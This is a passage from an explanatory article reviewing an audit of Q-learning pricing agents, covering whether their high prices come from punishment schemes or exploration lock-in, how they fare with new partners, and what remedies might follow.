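The audit gives a simpler explanation for the return to high prices than the earlier interpretation, that the sellers forgive after punishing. Once both policies are frozen, last period's two prices determine the next two. There are only 225 possible pairs of prices, so every sequence must eventually repeat. The pair, or cycle of pairs, that a sequence settles into is called an attractor.

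In 914 pairs (89 per cent), all 225 situations led to the same attractor. In such a pair, prices return after any disturbance, whether it was a cut, a rise or a random error. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared the trained pairs with pairs whose tables they had filled with random values:

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attractors | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of situations that lead to the largest attractor | 99.3% | 77.5% |
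| Prices return after a forced cut | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average steps until they return | 5.1 | 14.1 |

Even sellers that have learned nothing return to their old prices most of the time. After training, they return faster and almost always, and the price they return to is usually high.

Calvano and colleagues had already reported that prices came back from every possible situation in 92 per cent of their sessions, so the two studies agree on this fact but interpret it differently. Calvano and colleagues took this as sellers restarting cooperation, whereas Lopes de Moraes and De Losso see a system that can settle nowhere else.

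A single attractor doesn't rule out punishment, however. Under Pavlov, the rule that Bertrand and colleagues' Q-learners reached, if one of two players defects, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again. Every situation leads back to mutual cooperation, but the round of mutual defection is a punishment, and with suitable payoffs it makes defection unprofitable. So the return itself is not evidence of a punishment scheme, but the drop in price before it might deter a seller from undercutting.

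Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also checked whether the sellers' tables are too simple to hold a punishment rule. They wrote two such rules into tables of the same size and had a scripted rival undercut for five periods. Under the first rule, the seller punished the rival for exactly five periods and then forgave it. Under the second, known as grim trigger, the seller never stopped punishing. Table size therefore doesn't explain why the learned policies lack a clear punishment rule. Q-learning may still be unable to find grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues never saw it emerge, and they point out that random exploration would soon trap two sellers using it in a long price war.

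The learned tables look very different from the hand-written ones. Away from the usual prices, their entries form no visible pattern. A seller's reply to its rival's last price had an average rank correlation of only 0.18 with the reply that would earn the most in a single period.

### New partners

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen sellers from different training runs, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. In 7.4 per cent of the 2,000 new pairings, prices were below the competitive level.

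Differences in the prices that the original pairs had settled on don't explain this, because sellers whose pairs had settled on the same price did just as badly (0.138). Two sellers that have both learned to stay at 1.78 will stay there together if they start there. But the audit averaged over all 225 starting situations, and from almost any other starting point, sellers from different runs failed to reach a shared high price because each had learned a way to get there that worked only with its original partner.

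Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, had found a similar collapse with 20 prices. They attribute it to overfitting, in which each policy fits its training rival too closely. Collusion became robust when they limited what each seller could base its price on, for example to its own last price. Firms that coordinated such design choices could therefore end up with programs that collude with new rivals.

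In 2020, Calvano and colleagues also gave trained sellers new partners, but let them go on learning. The sellers' extra profit fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, almost the same drop as in the audit, where an index of 0.134 corresponds to about 22 per cent of the extra profit. In the 2020 study, the extra profit then rose again and settled at a somewhat lower level than before, in less than a tenth of the original training time. The frozen test measures what the sellers bring to a new partnership, but it can't show how quickly they would rebuild high prices.

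Pairing agents with strangers also can't show whether the original partners were punishing each other, since two sellers may share a private convention and also punish departures from it. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) adds that this test can't separate adaptation to one partner from the disruption that any new partner would cause.

### The deviation that pays

The most important test in the audit is therefore the search for a profitable deviation. If the rival's policy is frozen, a seller faces a one-player problem with 225 situations. Dynamic programming solves this problem exactly by working out the value of each situation from the values of those that can follow it. It therefore gives the full exploitability, whereas a trained exploiter gives only a lower bound.

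The best response raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best response, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

A small example shows how this is possible even when a single cut loses money. Suppose a seller earns 10 per period at the high price and 13 when it undercuts. If it then follows its old policy, it goes through a price war in which it earns 5, 7 and 9. Its total over the four periods is 34, compared with 40 if it had kept the high price. But the seller may be able to end the price war early. Suppose that when it answers the rival's drop with one particular price, it earns 8 and the rival immediately returns to the high price. The seller can then undercut again, and by alternating between the two prices it earns an average of 10.5 per period.

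Calvano and colleagues' test can't detect such a plan because it returns the deviating seller to its old policy after one period. The rival's reaction deters a single price cut but not a plan that takes the reaction into account.

The size of the gain suggests that some reactions even help the deviator. If a rival always charged 1.775, a seller that had also been charging 1.775 could gain only about 10 per cent by undercutting it in every period. The pairs differ too much for an exact comparison, but many sellers would probably have to steer their rival to higher prices at times to gain 17.5 per cent.

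### Do the two studies contradict each other?

Calvano and colleagues also checked for equilibrium, and the sellers appeared much closer to it in their results. In about half of the sessions, both sellers played a best response in the situations that occurred in normal play. The average loss from not doing so was 0.2 per cent. They concluded that even a very smart opponent could do little to exploit the trained sellers.

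Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this check was less demanding. On their reading, it changes one price, assumes the seller then returns to its old policy, and covers only situations that arise in normal play. The 2020 paper's description is ambiguous. It mentions solving a system of linear equations, which fits their reading, but it also calls the solution a best response to the rival's strategy.

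If their reading is right, the figures are compatible, because small improvements add up. With a discount factor of 0.95, a seller that finds an improvement worth 1 per cent of its total discounted profit in every period gains 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times that amount overall. Calvano and colleagues report an average loss of 1.8 per cent across all 225 situations, including those that never arise in normal play. With an average loss of that size, a plan that departs from normal play could gain 17.5 per cent.

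The audit also differed from the original experiment in training, which stopped after a fixed number of steps and reset the market every 10,000 steps. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs without resets until their behaviour was stable, as in the original experiment. A single price cut lost money in all five pairs, and the best response still gained 10.4 per cent on average. This is evidence that the gain doesn't come only from unfinished training, although the lower figure suggests that training accounts for some of it. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

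### Why nobody tries it

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the missed gains to the decline in exploration. As the sellers explore less, they nearly always stay around the same few prices. They get too little experience of other situations to learn that a longer deviation would be profitable.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that sellers can get locked in at high prices in this way. Suppose every value in both tables starts at zero, and both sellers happen to charge 1.78 throughout the exploration phase. Each profit raises that price's value, while all other values stay at zero. When exploration ends, both sellers choose the price with the highest value, so they charge 1.78 forever, although either could earn more by undercutting the other.

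The same argument applies to the competitive price, so where the sellers end up depends on chance during exploration. Chica and colleagues class this kind of lock-in as spurious collusion. They prove that it has a positive probability, but not that it is common, because they calculate the probability of a single sequence of events, which becomes less likely the longer the sellers explore. They also describe tables that produce punishment, including a form of grim trigger that is an equilibrium if the sellers are patient enough. Both kinds of collusion are therefore possible in theory, and the only way to tell which kind a given pair of sellers has learned is to test them.

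If lock-in depends on limited experience, coordination should be harder when sellers have more prices to choose from, because they have to spread the same amount of training over more situations. In the audit, the collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200.

The results for the largest numbers of prices may simply reflect too little training. With 200 prices, a table has 8 million entries, but training lasted only 2 million steps, so most entries never changed. The starting values in the 2020 tables favour a price of 1.58, which corresponds to an index of 0.23. If the audit used the same starting values, these sellers were mostly charging the price they had started with, which would also explain why the pairs hardly differed. Calvano and colleagues, who trained their sellers until they settled, still found 70 per cent of the extra profit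 with 100 prices.

### Other kinds of sellers

The audit covers one market and one kind of learner, which stores a separate value for every price in every situation. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. It also cites work in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested sellers that use neural networks and can charge any price within a range. These sellers trained for 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for the Q-learners. On average they gained about 30 per cent of the extra profit, less than the 40 per cent they would have gained by choosing prices at random. However, they gained more than 50 per cent in about one run in ten.

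With the policies frozen, 36 per cent of the forced one-period price cuts did not raise the seller's profit. Of these, 83 per cent still did not when the seller repeated the cut for five periods. When cuts did raise profit, the gains were usually tiny. Testing repeated cuts gives better evidence of deterrence than testing a single cut, but Frick did not calculate a full best response, a test the Q-learners failed.

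These sellers look more like real punishers in one respect, because the size of a deviation can affect the price they settle on. In a run that Frick presents as representative, small deviations led back to the high price, while large ones led to a lasting price close to the competitive level. Other runs had one or two prices at which the sellers could settle. By contrast, nine out of ten Q-learning pairs always returned to the same prices. The audit's tests with forced price rises, scripted rivals and new partners would also work on these sellers.

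### High prices without a threat

The audit still finds high prices, and nearly all of its criticism concerns the explanation for them. The original pairs of algorithms keep overcharging buyers as long as nobody disturbs them. Field evidence also gives reason for concern. According to Frick's summary of a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, margins rose by almost a third where nearby competitors had all adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly where only one had. Such studies usually can't establish whether a threat of punishment is responsible.

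The right remedy depends on why prices are high. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) cites the original forced-cut experiment, assumes that the sellers' policies contain a punishment scheme, and proposes to detect and dismantle it. If prices are high because no seller has tried the right deviation, removing the punishments may not lower prices. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* randomly varied who met whom and found that lasting partnerships raised prices even where no policy could retaliate.

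Breaking up the pairs might work better, and the operator of an online marketplace could do this by changing which sellers compete with each other. The effect would last only until the sellers learned to coordinate again, which took tens of thousands of periods in the simulations. If sellers change their prices hourly, 20,000 periods last more than two years, so changing partners annually would often interrupt relearning, but if they change prices every minute, relearning over the same number of periods takes only about two weeks.
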